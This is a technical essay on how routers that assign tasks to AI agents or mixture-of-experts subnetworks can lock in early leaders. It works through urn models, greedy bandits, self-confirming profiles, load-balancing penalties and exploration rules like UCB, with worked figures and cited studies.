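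Item-by-item editing still depends on good feedback and good summaries. When the same system learned to label financial terms during use, without access to correct answers, it was 67.3% accurate, while the model alone was 70.7% accurate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested it on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, where it scored 79%, but the model scored 90% when given all the original records. Original records are not always better. On AppWorld, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that worked examples raised accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.3%, far less than their edited notes did.

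Keeping every version of a description takes little storage, although none of these experiments measured its benefit. If the system also logs which version the router used for each decision, a developer can check whether B's share of the work fell just after a rewrite. Restoring the old text would not undo all the effects of a bad rewrite, because the success stores would still reflect the choices the router made while using it.

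A developer can also test a new description before the router uses it. Testing can take a lot of compute when agents have to carry out the test tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that GEPA, a method that repeatedly proposes and tests new prompts, used 68% of its input tokens on testing. Testing a router's description takes less compute because only the router has to run. The developer can keep a set of questions with known suitable agents, run the router with the old and new descriptions, and reject the new one if it sends more questions to the wrong agent. The set should include questions that need rare skills, such as backup repair, and the developer should vary the order of the agents so that an agent's position in the list does not decide the result.

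## How an early lead becomes permanent

A lenient gate or a bad rewrite puts false information into an agent's profile. But the worse agent can keep most of the work even if every stored success is genuine, every description is accurate and no agent changes. An early lead suffices if the router favours the leader strongly enough or stops testing the alternative.

### The urn model

The Pólya urn is the simplest model of this process. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another ball of the same colour, so that colour becomes more likely on the next draw. In routing, each colour stands for an agent and each ball for a stored success.

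Suppose agents A and B have n_A and n_B stored successes on database questions. The router sends the next question to A with probability

n_A^g / (n_A^g + n_B^g)

and otherwise to B. If the chosen agent succeeds, its store grows by one. If it fails, nothing changes. As before, A succeeds on 70% of questions and B on 90%, and the quality gate is perfect.

The exponent g measures how strongly the router favours the fuller store. If g is 0, each agent gets half the questions. If g is 1, the router splits them in proportion to stored successes. If g is 2, an agent with twice as many successes gets four times as many questions. If g is very large, the router almost always picks the agent with the fuller store.

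An operator could estimate g from the logs, although no router in the published systems has it as a setting. If one agent has four times as many successes as an equally suitable rival and gets eight times as many questions, g is log 8 / log 4, or 1.5. Rankings tend to raise g. De Pasquale and colleagues observe that people using recommender systems pay most attention to the top of a list, so a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in exposure.

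### Equal skill: luck sets the shares

First suppose that A and B are equally good and g is 1. Failures slow the process but do not change the odds, since they add nothing to either store, so we can follow only the successes.

If both agents start with one success, the chance that the next two successes go first to A and then to B is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In general, any particular order of n new successes in which A gets k of them has probability

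k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

A can gain k of n new successes in n! / (k! × (n − k)!) different orders. Multiplying that number by the probability of each order gives 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of k. After 100 new successes, A is as likely to have gained none of them as 50 or all 100.

Each agent's share eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one of the two equally good agents ends up with more than three-quarters of the work. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that if the agents start with a and b successes, the first agent's final share is a random draw from the Beta(a, b) distribution. For one success each, this is the flat distribution just derived.

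Larger starting stores reduce the role of luck. When each agent starts with five examples, as in FlyRoute, one agent still ends up with more than two-thirds of the work 29% of the time. When A has 45 examples and B has 5, A's final share will be close to 90%, and B has almost no chance of catching up. Users lose nothing as long as the agents are equally good, but the shares don't measure skill.

### Unequal skill: the better agent wins slowly

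Now return to success rates of 70% and 90%, still with g at 1. On average, each question adds p_A × n_A / (n_A + n_B) to A's store and p_B × n_B / (n_A + n_B) to B's. In percentage terms, then, the two stores grow at rates in the ratio p_A to p_B. If they start at a and b, this gives

n_A = a × (n_B / b)^(p_A / p_B)

B's store grows faster in percentage terms, so B must eventually overtake A. Setting n_A equal to n_B gives the size of the stores when they draw level:

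N = b × (a / b)^(p_B / (p_B − p_A))

If A starts with 45 successes and B with 5, their counts become equal at N = 5 × 9^4.5, or about 98,400 successes each. To reach that point, A has to answer about 140,500 questions and B about 109,300, for a total of about 250,000. Sending A's questions to B instead would have produced about 28,000 more good answers.

| Questions so far | B's routing share |
|---|---|
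| 0 | 10% |
| 1,240 | 20% |
| 3,700 | 25% |
| 250,000 | 50% |
| 2.5 billion | 90% |

These figures describe average growth. Luck in B's first few questions can easily make the crossover come ten times sooner or later.

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) confirms that when the feedback is linear, as it is here, the agent with the greatest "fitness" (here, the highest success rate) is certain to end up with a share approaching 100%. The others keep getting occasional tasks, so this is not strictly lock-in. But an operator whose system handles 1,000 database questions a day would wait more than eight months for B to draw level, and almost 7,000 years for B to reach 90%.

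### Stronger feedback: the worse agent can win for good

When g is above 1, an early lead can outweigh a difference in skill. The ratio n_A / n_B rises, on average, if A's store is growing faster than B's in percentage terms:

p_A × n_A^(g − 1) > p_B × n_B^(g − 1)

Rearranging gives the lead that A needs:

n_A / n_B > (p_B / p_A)^(1 / (g − 1))

Once A's lead passes this threshold, average growth carries it further away, so it never comes back.

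| g | Lead at which A pulls away from B |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 152 to 1 |
| 1.10 | 12.3 to 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1.50 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 2.00 | 1.3 to 1 |

A's lead of 45 to 5 is a ratio of 9 to 1, which is large enough to last if g is above about 1.11. A router only slightly more biased towards the fuller store than a proportional router would therefore, on average, favour A permanently.

Averages do not settle the matter when the agents start level. For that case, imagine that each agent has its own timer. An agent with k successes waits a random time for the next one, with an average of 1 / (p × k^g). Whichever timer finishes first adds a success to that agent's store, which reproduces the urn's probabilities exactly. The average time an agent needs to collect infinitely many successes is

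(1/p) × (1/k^g + 1/(k + 1)^g + 1/(k + 2)^g + …)

where k is now the number it starts with. When g is above 1, this sum is finite. One agent therefore gets through an infinite number of successes while the other is still on some finite number, and from then on the slower agent never gets another.

When g is 2 and each agent starts with one success, the worse agent wins this race about 38% of the time. When each starts with five, it still wins about 25% of the time. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns* finds more generally that when feedback is strong enough, a single agent takes all but a finite number of the additions, and chance helps determine which one. Greater fitness improves an agent's odds but no longer guarantees that it wins.

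Agents with little exposure also suffer most from such loops. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, prove this for a simplified recommender that suggests papers to cite. The feedback worsens its underestimates faster for papers that researchers are less likely to come across.

### When old successes fade

The urn never forgets, so each new success matters less than the one before. A system that discounts old results behaves differently. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, analyse a rule of this kind for an investment fund with two traders. Each day, the owners check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If the trader has done well, they transfer to them a fraction γ of the other's share. If not, they change nothing. For routing, the rule after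 a success by agent i is

new s_i = s_i + γ × (1 − s_i)

With a constant γ, the worse agent can end up with everything. If the better agent starts with share x and the worse one has success rate p, the chance of this is at least

(1 − x)^(1 / (p × γ))

If B starts with 10% of the questions and γ is 0.1, the chance that B's share shrinks to zero is at least 0.9^14.3, or about 22%. A proportional urn with the same starting shares would instead eventually favour B. Smaller steps reduce the chance of B losing its whole share. Another bound in the paper shows that this chance is at most about 8% when γ is 0.001, and it falls to zero as γ does.

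Shrinking the steps over time can remove the risk. If the step after n tasks is C / (C + n), the better agent is certain to win when C is no greater than 1/p, and may lose when C is larger. Since p cannot exceed 1, setting C to 1 is always safe. The ordinary Pólya urn has steps of almost exactly this size.

Greater safety means slower learning. In a follow-up paper, *How fast is the bandit?*, Lamberton and Pagès show that with C at 1, the share of the worse agent, A, falls in proportion to n raised to the power −(p_B − p_A). For success rates of 70% and 90%, halving A's share takes 32 times as many tasks. For rates of 85% and 90%, it takes about a million times as many. Lamberton and Pagès think close contests are the usual case, and they suggest adding a small, gradually fading penalty for poor results.

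If a system learns only from successes and discounts old results at a constant rate, a run of luck can permanently shut out the better agent. Discounting may still be worthwhile, because it helps the system detect changes in its agents.

### Always picking the highest success rate

If the system keeps records of failures and ranks agents by success rate, an agent doesn't seem more skilled just because it has more recorded successes. Lock-in can still happen if the router is greedy, meaning it always picks the agent with the highest observed success rate.

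Suppose the router tries each agent once. B has a 10% chance of failing and A has a 70% chance of succeeding, so both happen 7% of the time. B's recorded rate is then 0%. A's rate can fall as it answers more questions, but its first success keeps the rate above zero, so the router never tries B again. Users get 20 fewer good answers per 100 questions than they would have gotten from B.

More initial trials help less than one might expect. With five each, B would fail all of them only once in 100,000 attempts, but A can keep the work even if B does better than that. If B succeeds three times out of five, its recorded rate is 60%, below A's true rate of 70%, and A keeps the work as long as its own average never drops to 60%. The total probability that A stays ahead from the start is about 3.4%, roughly half the figure for one trial each.

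Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that this slow decline is general. They study a sequence of customers who each read all earlier reviews of two products and choose the one that looks better. If each product starts with N₀ reviews and the true success rates differ by Δ, the chance that nobody ever tries the better product is at least on the order of

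(1/√N₀) × e^(−c × N₀ × Δ²)

where c is a constant. When the products are close in quality, the exponential term hardly matters, and cutting the risk to a tenth takes about 100 times as many initial reviews. The expected regret grows in proportion to the number of customers, while for good bandit algorithms it grows only with the logarithm.

The same paper finds that marking down products with few reviews does not help customers, because the failure probability still has a lower bound of the same order. This result matters for designs such as CADMAS-CTX, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each agent's average. Moderate optimism about uncertain products reduces the risk but leaves some chance of permanent failure.

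Deliberate experiments can also stop too soon. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop unsure which of two prices is more profitable may settle on the wrong one forever, even if it experiments in the way that maximises its expected profit. Because the shop values future profits less than present ones, at some point another test no longer seems worth the cost.

Users may give up on the better agent even if they are willing to try a second one when the first disappoints them. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) model this in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. Each user makes a fixed number of choices in a row and plans them as well as possible, including any experiments that would improve their results within the session. Each choice carries a small penalty, and users can skip a turn. With two options and any session length, there is a positive probability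 that users give up on the better option after a limited number of tries. If a bad record makes an experiment not worth the penalty for one user, the next user starts with the same record and doesn't try it either. The result holds whether users care about their total success, their best result or their worst.

### Self-confirming profiles

After the unlucky start with five trials each, the system's records show A succeeding about 70% of the time and B 60%. A's figure is right, but B's is 30 points too low and stays that way because the router never sends B another question.

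A set of profiles in this state is self-confirming: every prediction that the system tests is right, and it never tests the wrong ones. More exactly, let q_i(x) be the predicted success rate of agent i on tasks of kind x, and p_i(x) the true rate. The router picks the agent a(x) with the highest prediction. The profiles are self-confirming if

q_a(x)(x) = p_a(x)(x) for every kind of task x

and they do harm if, for some x, another agent has a higher true rate than a(x). In the example, any estimate of B below 70% would satisfy the equation equally well.

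Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show that beliefs about which success rates are possible determine whether greedy choice can fail. They call a possible set of success rates a "decoy" if the option it ranks best is actually a worse one and it gives that option's correct success rate. When the number of possible sets is finite, a greedy rule can get permanently stuck on a worse option if and only if a decoy exists. The probability of getting stuck may be very small, though, and their proof gives only a weak lower bound on it.

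Prior knowledge can rule out decoys. If the developers knew that the two agents' success rates summed to 160%, they could infer from A's 70% success rate that B's is 90%. Ordinary profiles have no such link between agents, so developers can't infer anything about B from A's results.

A self-confirming profile resembles a stable point in the theory of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that influence the data used to judge them. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines the expected error of a model θ' on the data that result from using a model θ:

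DPR(θ, θ') = average error of θ' on the data produced by θ

A model θ is stable if no other model θ' has a lower DPR(θ, θ'), the error of θ' on the data that θ produces, so retraining on that data gives no reason to change θ. A model is optimal if it minimises DPR(θ, θ), the error on its own data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

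In routing, θ stands for the profiles, and the data are the results of the tasks assigned using them. Rebuilding a self-confirming profile from its own log does not change the router's choices. Many performative predictions change people's behaviour, whereas the router in this example changes only which results the system records.

Even an optimal model in this sense could be a bad router, because the theory scores models on prediction error, and an agent that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that influence outcomes and whose predictions no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes, and it raises a similar doubt about whether such predictions are valuable.

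Operators should therefore not take accurate predictions on live traffic as evidence that routing works well. In the example, a dashboard would show predicted and observed success rates of 70% month after month. Only results from B on the same kind of question would reveal the problem.

### Predictive policing

The best-known study of this kind of loop, by Ensign and colleagues, concerns software that tells police where to patrol. Officers find crime only where they go, and the software learns from what they find. The study uses an urn model of two districts. Each day, an officer visits one district with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and any crime the officer discovers adds to that district's count.

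The policing urn is the routing urn with g at 1. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the urn eventually sends all the police to the second. That is a failure for Ensign and colleagues, who want each district to get police in proportion to its crime. In routing, the same outcome would be a success, because ideally every task goes to the best agent.

To test the model, the researchers used data on Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents (609) with the runner-up (379), and then with a randomly chosen district (7). As a proxy for true crime rates, they used estimates of daily drug use from public health surveys, which were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents respectively. If police were allocated in proportion to these rates, the first district would receive 56.7%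 of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random district. In 1,000 simulated runs of the urn, with old incidents gradually removed, its share converged to 100% in both cases.

Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error, because residents can report crimes wherever the police happen to be. When reported and discovered incidents had equal weight, the urn no longer sent everyone to one district, but it still settled on the wrong split. Of the combined total for the two busiest districts, the researchers' equations gave the busiest about 60% instead of 56.7%. For a router, the equivalent of a resident's report would be evidence that doesn't depend on its choices, such as a regular test of every agent.

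Their correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If the police go to a district 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the incidents they discover there. If they go to the other 10% of the time, it drops only 10%. With two districts or agents, the expected additions per task are

for A: s_A × p_A × s_B

for B: s_B × p_B × s_A

The routing shares cancel out because they appear in both expressions, so the stores grow in the ratio p_A to p_B. With this method, the agents with 45 and 5 successes would draw level after about 870 questions on average instead of 250,000. A system can apply the same idea without discarding data by keeping every success but giving it less weight the more often the router picks that agent.

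Routing by the corrected counts alone would send 44% of the questions to A and 56% to B, for an overall success rate of 81%. An operator would do better to use the corrected counts to identify B as the better agent and then send it most of the work. A should still get some tasks, because the correction only works if both agents keep receiving them.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system then used in Los Angeles and other cities. They ran a version of its prediction method 300 times, each for a simulated year, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The split of police varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around the right values when the correction was applied.

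These results depend on assumptions that may not hold in real policing. In the simulation, officers discover crime and residents report it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge strong evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say that their correction might then fail. The model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime, and their case for proportional policing assumes just enough officers to stop every crime. For routing, uneven reporting is the most serious problem, because a quality gate that is more lenient with one agent has the same effect. Discarding successes according to routing share would not remove that bias.

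### When a lead does not last

Lock-in is much less likely when one agent is far better than the other. If A's success rate were 30% instead of 70%, a proportional router would bring the stores level from 45 and 5 after about 440 questions. If it were 85%, the stores would not be level until each held about 750 quadrillion successes. With a greedy router and five initial trials, lowering A's success rate from 70% to 30% would reduce the chance of immediate lock-in from 3.4% to less than 0.05%, because B would have to succeed no more than once in five attempts. But choosing the wrong agent also does less harm when the two are close. With success rates of 85% and 90%, permanent lock-in loses five good answers in every 100.

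A router that strongly favours full stores can permanently favour the weaker agent, even when the gap in skill is large. With g at 2 and success rates of 30% for A and 90% for B, A pulls away once its lead passes 3 to 1, so a start of 45 to 5 locks B out.

Varied tasks can also prevent lock-in. This is simplest when agents have distinct specialities, as in FlyRoute's test, because the wording of a question then usually identifies the right agent whatever the stores contain. Variety can also help among similar agents if results on one task improve predictions about others. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoys exist when success depends on a weighted sum of a task's features and the tasks vary enough along every feature. If the prediction for each kind of task can vary more freely, almost every case has a decoy. This is in tension with the earlier advice to keep separate records for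 each kind of task, because an agent's results on one kind of question then can't correct a mistake about another.

The most dependable protection is to ask more than one agent. If both agents answered every question, A's store would grow by an average of 0.7 successes per question and B's by 0.9. The stores would be equal after 200 questions and 400 answers, at 185 successes each. Asking both agents only some of the time takes fewer answers, and it is enough to correct a router that compares success rates, because B's estimate keeps improving until it overtakes A's.

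Sending some questions to both agents may not correct a router that compares totals. Suppose g is 2, the system sends one question in ten to both agents, and A starts with 45 recorded successes to B's 5. On average, A's lead shrinks from 9:1 to about 6:1 and then stops shrinking. A still receives 97% of the other questions, even though the record by then contains ample evidence that B is better.

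## When agents specialise too far

The calculations so far held each agent's ability fixed, however many questions it received. But agents that learn from their own past work improve at the tasks they receive, so a router that favours one agent can create a difference in skill between agents that started out equal.

### When dividing the work helps

Suppose a system receives 100 database questions and 100 code reviews, and its two agents succeed at these rates.

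| | Database questions | Code reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | 70% |

If B takes all the database questions and A takes all the code reviews, users get 180 good answers. Splitting both kinds of task evenly or sending everything to one agent gives 160, so specialisation adds 20 good answers.

Now suppose A succeeds on only 50% of code reviews and B on 80%. B is better at both kinds of task, so the router should send B everything, which would produce 170 good answers. A is then idle, which is right as long as B can handle the load.

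If B has time for only 100 tasks, it should do the code reviews and leave the database questions to A, even though B does better on database questions than on code reviews. This gives 80 + 70 = 150 good answers, while swapping the tasks gives 90 + 50 = 140. B's lead over A is 30 points on code reviews but only 20 on database questions. Economists call this comparative advantage. A router with information only about what each agent does best would choose the worse arrangement.

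Complete specialisation also makes each kind of task depend on one agent. If a bad edit cut B's success rate on database questions to 40%, A could still answer 70% of them. But A would have no recent record of answering them, and if agents learn from practice, A might no longer be a good substitute.

### When practice changes the agents

AgentNet's agents imitate steps from their own past tasks, and the hospital-records agent in the memory experiments more than doubled its success rate by storing checked examples. A simple rule for this kind of learning is

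new p_i = p_i + r × s_i × (m_i − p_i)

where p_i is the agent's success rate, s_i is its routing share and m_i is the highest rate it can reach. The constant r is the fraction of the remaining gap that an agent would close in one round if it received every task.

Suppose A starts at 50% and can reach 80%, B starts at 60% and can reach 90%, and r is 0.5. A few lucky early results lead the system to rate A higher, so the router sends A 90% of the tasks. The table compares the agents' success rates with those they would have reached with equal practice.

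| Rounds completed | A, with 90% of tasks | B, with 10% of tasks | A, with half | B, with half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 63.5% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 62.9% | 63.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 64.3% | 67.3% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 66.8% | 72.9% | 82.9% |

The belief that A is better was false at the start but true after one round. In the earlier examples of lock-in, a fair test of both agents would have revealed the mistake, but here a fair test after the first round would favour A.

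The profile correctly describes what the agents can do now, but the router has trained the wrong agent, since A cannot get past 80% and B could have reached 90%. With 100 tasks per round, equal practice would have revealed this and still produced about 333 good answers over the first five rounds, compared with 334 under the lopsided split.

If both agents could reach 90%, the mistake would leave users worse off only in the early rounds, and concentrating the work would produce one good agent faster. Operators rarely know these limits, and when one agent gets most of the work, the log gives little evidence of how good the other could become.

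In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar model in which skill has no upper limit. Each agent's skill grows in proportion to its share of the work, and the more skilled agent's share grows in proportion to its lead in skill. They prove that if two agents start with equal skill, any difference in their shares leads to one agent getting all the work. A real agent's skill levels off, so a neglected agent that still gets some work would have a chance to catch up.

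### Collapse in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have measured this mechanism best inside single neural networks. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. *RouterInterp* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues with finding that, without intervention, such models tend to use only a few experts and leave the others undertrained. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) cites reports of the problem from as early as 2014.

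Reinforcement can cause collapse even if no expert is better than another. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) gives each of two experts a score r_i. At each step, the chosen expert's score rises and both scores decay:

new r_i = r_i + η × (a × chosen_i − d × r_i)

Here chosen_i is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the other, a is the strength of reinforcement, d is the rate of decay and η is a small step size. The router picks expert i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/T), so a lower temperature T makes it pick the expert with the higher r_i more often.

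If *a* is at most 2*dT*, the experts settle at equal shares. Above that threshold, the even split is unstable and one expert ends up with a larger share. Solving Kiselev's equations gives a split of about 75 to 25 when *a* is 10% above the threshold, and about 93 to 7 when it is 50% above. In the second case, the router switches to the neglected expert only if an outside preference for that expert exceeds about 14% of *a*.

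Neglected experts can also take a long time to recover. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) studies two experts, one of which has a tiny share but a steady advantage. Under ordinary training, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its share, so an expert with 0.1% of the probability needs about ten times as long as one with 1%. Recovery is slow because the expert contributes little to the output, which weakens the training signal for its score, and because any change in that score hardly affects its share. In another simplified model, the paper proves that every share eventually settles above zero if the experts keep learning, so collapse can last a long time without being permanent.

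Sometimes the underlying problem is that the router cannot tell tasks apart. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast series such as electricity use and weather. Many of these models first rescale each stretch of data by subtracting its average and dividing by its variability. This removes much of the difference between calm and volatile stretches, even though they may need different experts.

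A feedback effect in the training gradient then worsens the imbalance, because the expert with the larger share improves faster and the router shifts towards whichever expert has the lower error. When the researchers trained the router, the experts and part of the underlying network together, the router settled completely on one of five experts in seven of 12 configurations.

Giving the same router the raw data restored nearly equal use of the five experts. It scored between 1.41 and 1.57 on a scale where 0 means using a single expert and 1.61 means using all five equally. The researchers also tried 12 versions of standard remedies, including load balancing, without changing the router's input. The best reduced forecasting error by 10.9%, but very strong load balancing increased it by 67.7%. The paper's full design also freezes the underlying network, which removes part of the feedback.

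These results come mainly from forecasting models, but the same problem could affect a router for agents. If profiles no longer list the skills that distinguish two agents, the router has no good basis for dividing work between them. Forcing equal shares would spread the tasks without matching them to the right agents.

### What load balancing costs

The usual remedy for collapse is to add a penalty for uneven use to the model's training objective:

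penalty = N × sum over experts of (f_i × P_i)

N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of assignments that expert i received, and P_i is the average probability that the router gave it. The penalty is 1 when all experts are used equally and N when everything is sent to one expert.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) measured a side effect of this penalty. A router holds a list of numbers for each expert, representing the kind of token it sends there. The penalty adjusts every expert's list after each token, even if the expert did not receive that token, so the lists become more alike. In two models with a billion parameters each, the average similarity between lists was about 0.61 with the penalty and 0.21 with a different balancing method.

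The alternative method raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones, but uses the adjusted scores only to choose experts. The researchers also tested a router that is not trained by gradient descent. It represents each expert by a running average of the tokens that expert has received, and uses the same score adjustment. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

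| Balancing method | Perplexity on web text | Busiest expert's load above average |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 20.54 | 52.6% |
| Score adjustment | 20.40 | 8.4% |
| Running averages with score adjustment | 21.01 | 3.7% |

Score adjustment beat the penalty on both load balance and perplexity, though the perplexity gap is small and each method had only one training run. Of the three methods, the running-average router most resembles a system that profiles agents by their past work. It balanced the load best but predicted worst, with most of the extra error on rare tokens and none on the most common ones. Averages represent typical work much better than rare work, much as descriptions can lose an agent's rare skills.

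A router can use all its experts equally even if they haven't specialised, for example by picking them at random. In tests with mixtures of text-classification tasks, Li and colleagues found that balancing penalties evened out the load but hardly changed how much one kind of task dominated each expert's training. Their method, which groups examples that push an expert's settings in similar directions, increased this specialisation. It also raised accuracy by 1.10 percentage points over training without balancing.

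A balancing rule can even hide useful information. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) shows in a simplified model that a balancing penalty trains the router to ignore whatever all its inputs have in common. Similarly, if a system enforced equal shares among agents during a surge of database questions, it could send work away from the database specialist because so many of the tasks suited it.

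### Specialists in agent teams and markets

In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulate a market of GPT-4 agents. The market assigns each task using a score that combines an agent's reputation, its current workload, and the match between its capabilities and the task. Feedback after each task updates the agent's reputation and recorded capabilities, which creates a reinforcing loop. The workload term creates a balancing loop.

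Over 50 rounds, specialists emerged and task completion improved. This fits the idea that a system can create its own specialists. But all the agents used the same underlying model, so some of the specialisation may exist only in their records. Giving the agents one another's tasks would show whether their abilities had also diverged.

*TacoMAS*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), reinforces successful agents within a single query. It assembles a team of five agents that work in rounds. After each round, a judging model scores every agent's contribution, and a supervising model writes advice into the agents' memories. Less often, the supervisor can remove agents with persistently low scores, add new ones or change which agents communicate with each other.

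The researchers model the reinforcement with replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology in which types with above-average success become more common. It has the same form as the earlier equation for generative models that learn from their own selected outputs, with an agent's contribution score replacing an output's score. The equation simplifies the real system, in which the supervisor coaches weak agents as well as strong ones.

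TacoMAS beat the strongest competing system by an average of 13.3% across four benchmarks. It limits how many agents and links can change at once, so one bad judgment cannot change the whole team at once. It also forms a new team for each query, which prevents an early mistake from affecting later queries. The results therefore do not show that the same reinforcement would be safe in profiles that last for months.

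### Concentration without a loop

A router can send nearly all its work to one agent even without a feedback loop. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers trained once on fixed data that included the results of all 11 available models. As the researchers raised the budget per query, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An ideal selector, with access to every result and a rule to break ties by choosing the cheapest model, sent fewer than 20% of queries to GPT-4.

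For 94.7% of the test queries, the routers could choose between equally good affordable models at different prices. To find out why they still overpaid, the researchers split each router's score for a model into its average over all queries and a part specific to the query. Three types of router preferred the more expensive of two equally good models 93% to 99% of the time when using only the averages, but 46% to 49% of the time when using only the query-specific parts. The routers had learned that GPT-4 is generally better and favoured it even when it made no difference to the answer.

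In another test without a loop, the work went to the smallest model instead. Garg and Sagtani trained routers to predict the smallest of four Gemma models that could answer each query well. The smallest of the four was the correct label for 79.3% of the training queries, and routers trained without a correction for this imbalance sent it every query. Routers trained on random inputs or shuffled labels did the same, which shows that the proportions of the labels were enough to cause this.

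When one agent gets most of the work, a feedback loop may not be the cause. An operator can check by running a copy of the system with the agents' early records swapped. If a different agent dominates, the early lead caused the concentration. If the same agent dominates again, it may be better at the work, or the router may be biased towards it regardless of its record.

### Caps and minimum shares

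A cap limits how much of the work one agent can receive. For the first pair of agents, who are each better at one kind of task, a cap of 60% of all tasks loses no good answers because the best division gives each agent half. For the second pair, where B is better at everything, a cap of 75% moves 50 of the 200 tasks to A. Moving 50 database questions loses 10 good answers, and moving 50 code reviews loses 15. To limit the loss, the router should move the tasks on which the agents differ least, which requires reliable records of both agents on both kinds of task.

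Caps also do little to spread work across a large pool of agents. If the favourite among 50 agents reaches its cap, the router can send the overflow to its second choice, leaving the other 48 without work.

A minimum share gives every agent some practice and keeps its record current. If B succeeds on 90% of database questions and A on 70%, reserving 10% of the questions for A means two fewer good answers per 100. In the learning example, where B had the greater potential, a 10% share would let B overtake A after 22 rounds, and the router could then switch to B. With a 2% share, this would take 110 rounds, and with no share it would never happen.

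Guaranteeing each agent a minimum share of the work takes up more of the tasks as the pool grows. With 50 agents, a 1% minimum commits half of all tasks before the router assigns any, and many of those tasks would go to agents with no prospect of doing them well. In a large pool, an operator needs to reserve extra work for agents whose results could plausibly change the router's choices.

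## Giving neglected agents work: exploration

Exploration means sending some tasks to agents that do not currently look best, to learn about them. Guaranteeing each agent a minimum share of tasks is a crude form of exploration, because the share stays the same even when the results could not change the router's choices. Bandit algorithms are more selective. For each task, they consider both an agent's record and how much evidence supports it. They can prevent lock-in between two agents while losing only a few good answers per 100,000 tasks. But with dozens of agents and kinds of task, testing every combination can take more tasks than the system receives.

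### Rules for choosing an agent

In the standard bandit problem, a router assigns T tasks, one at a time, to K agents. Agent i succeeds at a fixed rate p_i, which the router does not know, and the router observes only the results of the agents it picks. If p_best is the highest success rate and n_i is the number of tasks that agent i receives,

expected regret = sum over agents of (p_best − p_i) × (expected n_i)

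A greedy router can lock in the wrong agent, so its expected regret can grow in proportion to T. The simplest remedy is ε-greedy, in which the router picks an agent at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest recorded success rate. Suppose A succeeds on 70% of tasks, B on 90%, and ε is 10%. Even after the router has identified B as better, it still sends A one task in 20. For as long as the system runs, about 1,000 more tasks in every 100,000 fail than if B handled them all.

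An operator can reduce this loss by lowering ε over time. *RouteWeaver* (2026) does something similar when training a router to choose among several modes of working. At first the training program assigns a mode to every query, because the router's early preferences could otherwise leave some modes without enough practice. It then reduces the share of queries it assigns linearly to zero.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add a bonus for uncertainty instead of choosing at random. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published the best-known version in 2002. The router tries each agent once and from then on picks the agent with the highest

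score_i = (successes of i) / n_i + √(2 × ln t / n_i)

where t is the number of tasks so far. The bonus shrinks each time agent i gets a task and grows slowly while it waits. The table applies the rule to the unlucky start that locks in a greedy router, in which A succeeds on its first task and B fails.

| Task | A's record | B's record | A's score | B's score | Agent chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
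| 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2.18 | 1.18 | A | Success |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2.05 | 1.48 | A | Failure |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1.63 | 1.67 | B | Success |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.70 | 1.77 | B | Success |

B's bonus grew while it waited, and A's first failure was enough to give B another chance. After six tasks, each agent has two successes out of three.

Some routers also try every agent a few times early on. *Ballad* (2026), which chooses among language models that search for heuristics, gives each model an infinite score until it has made a minimum number of attempts.

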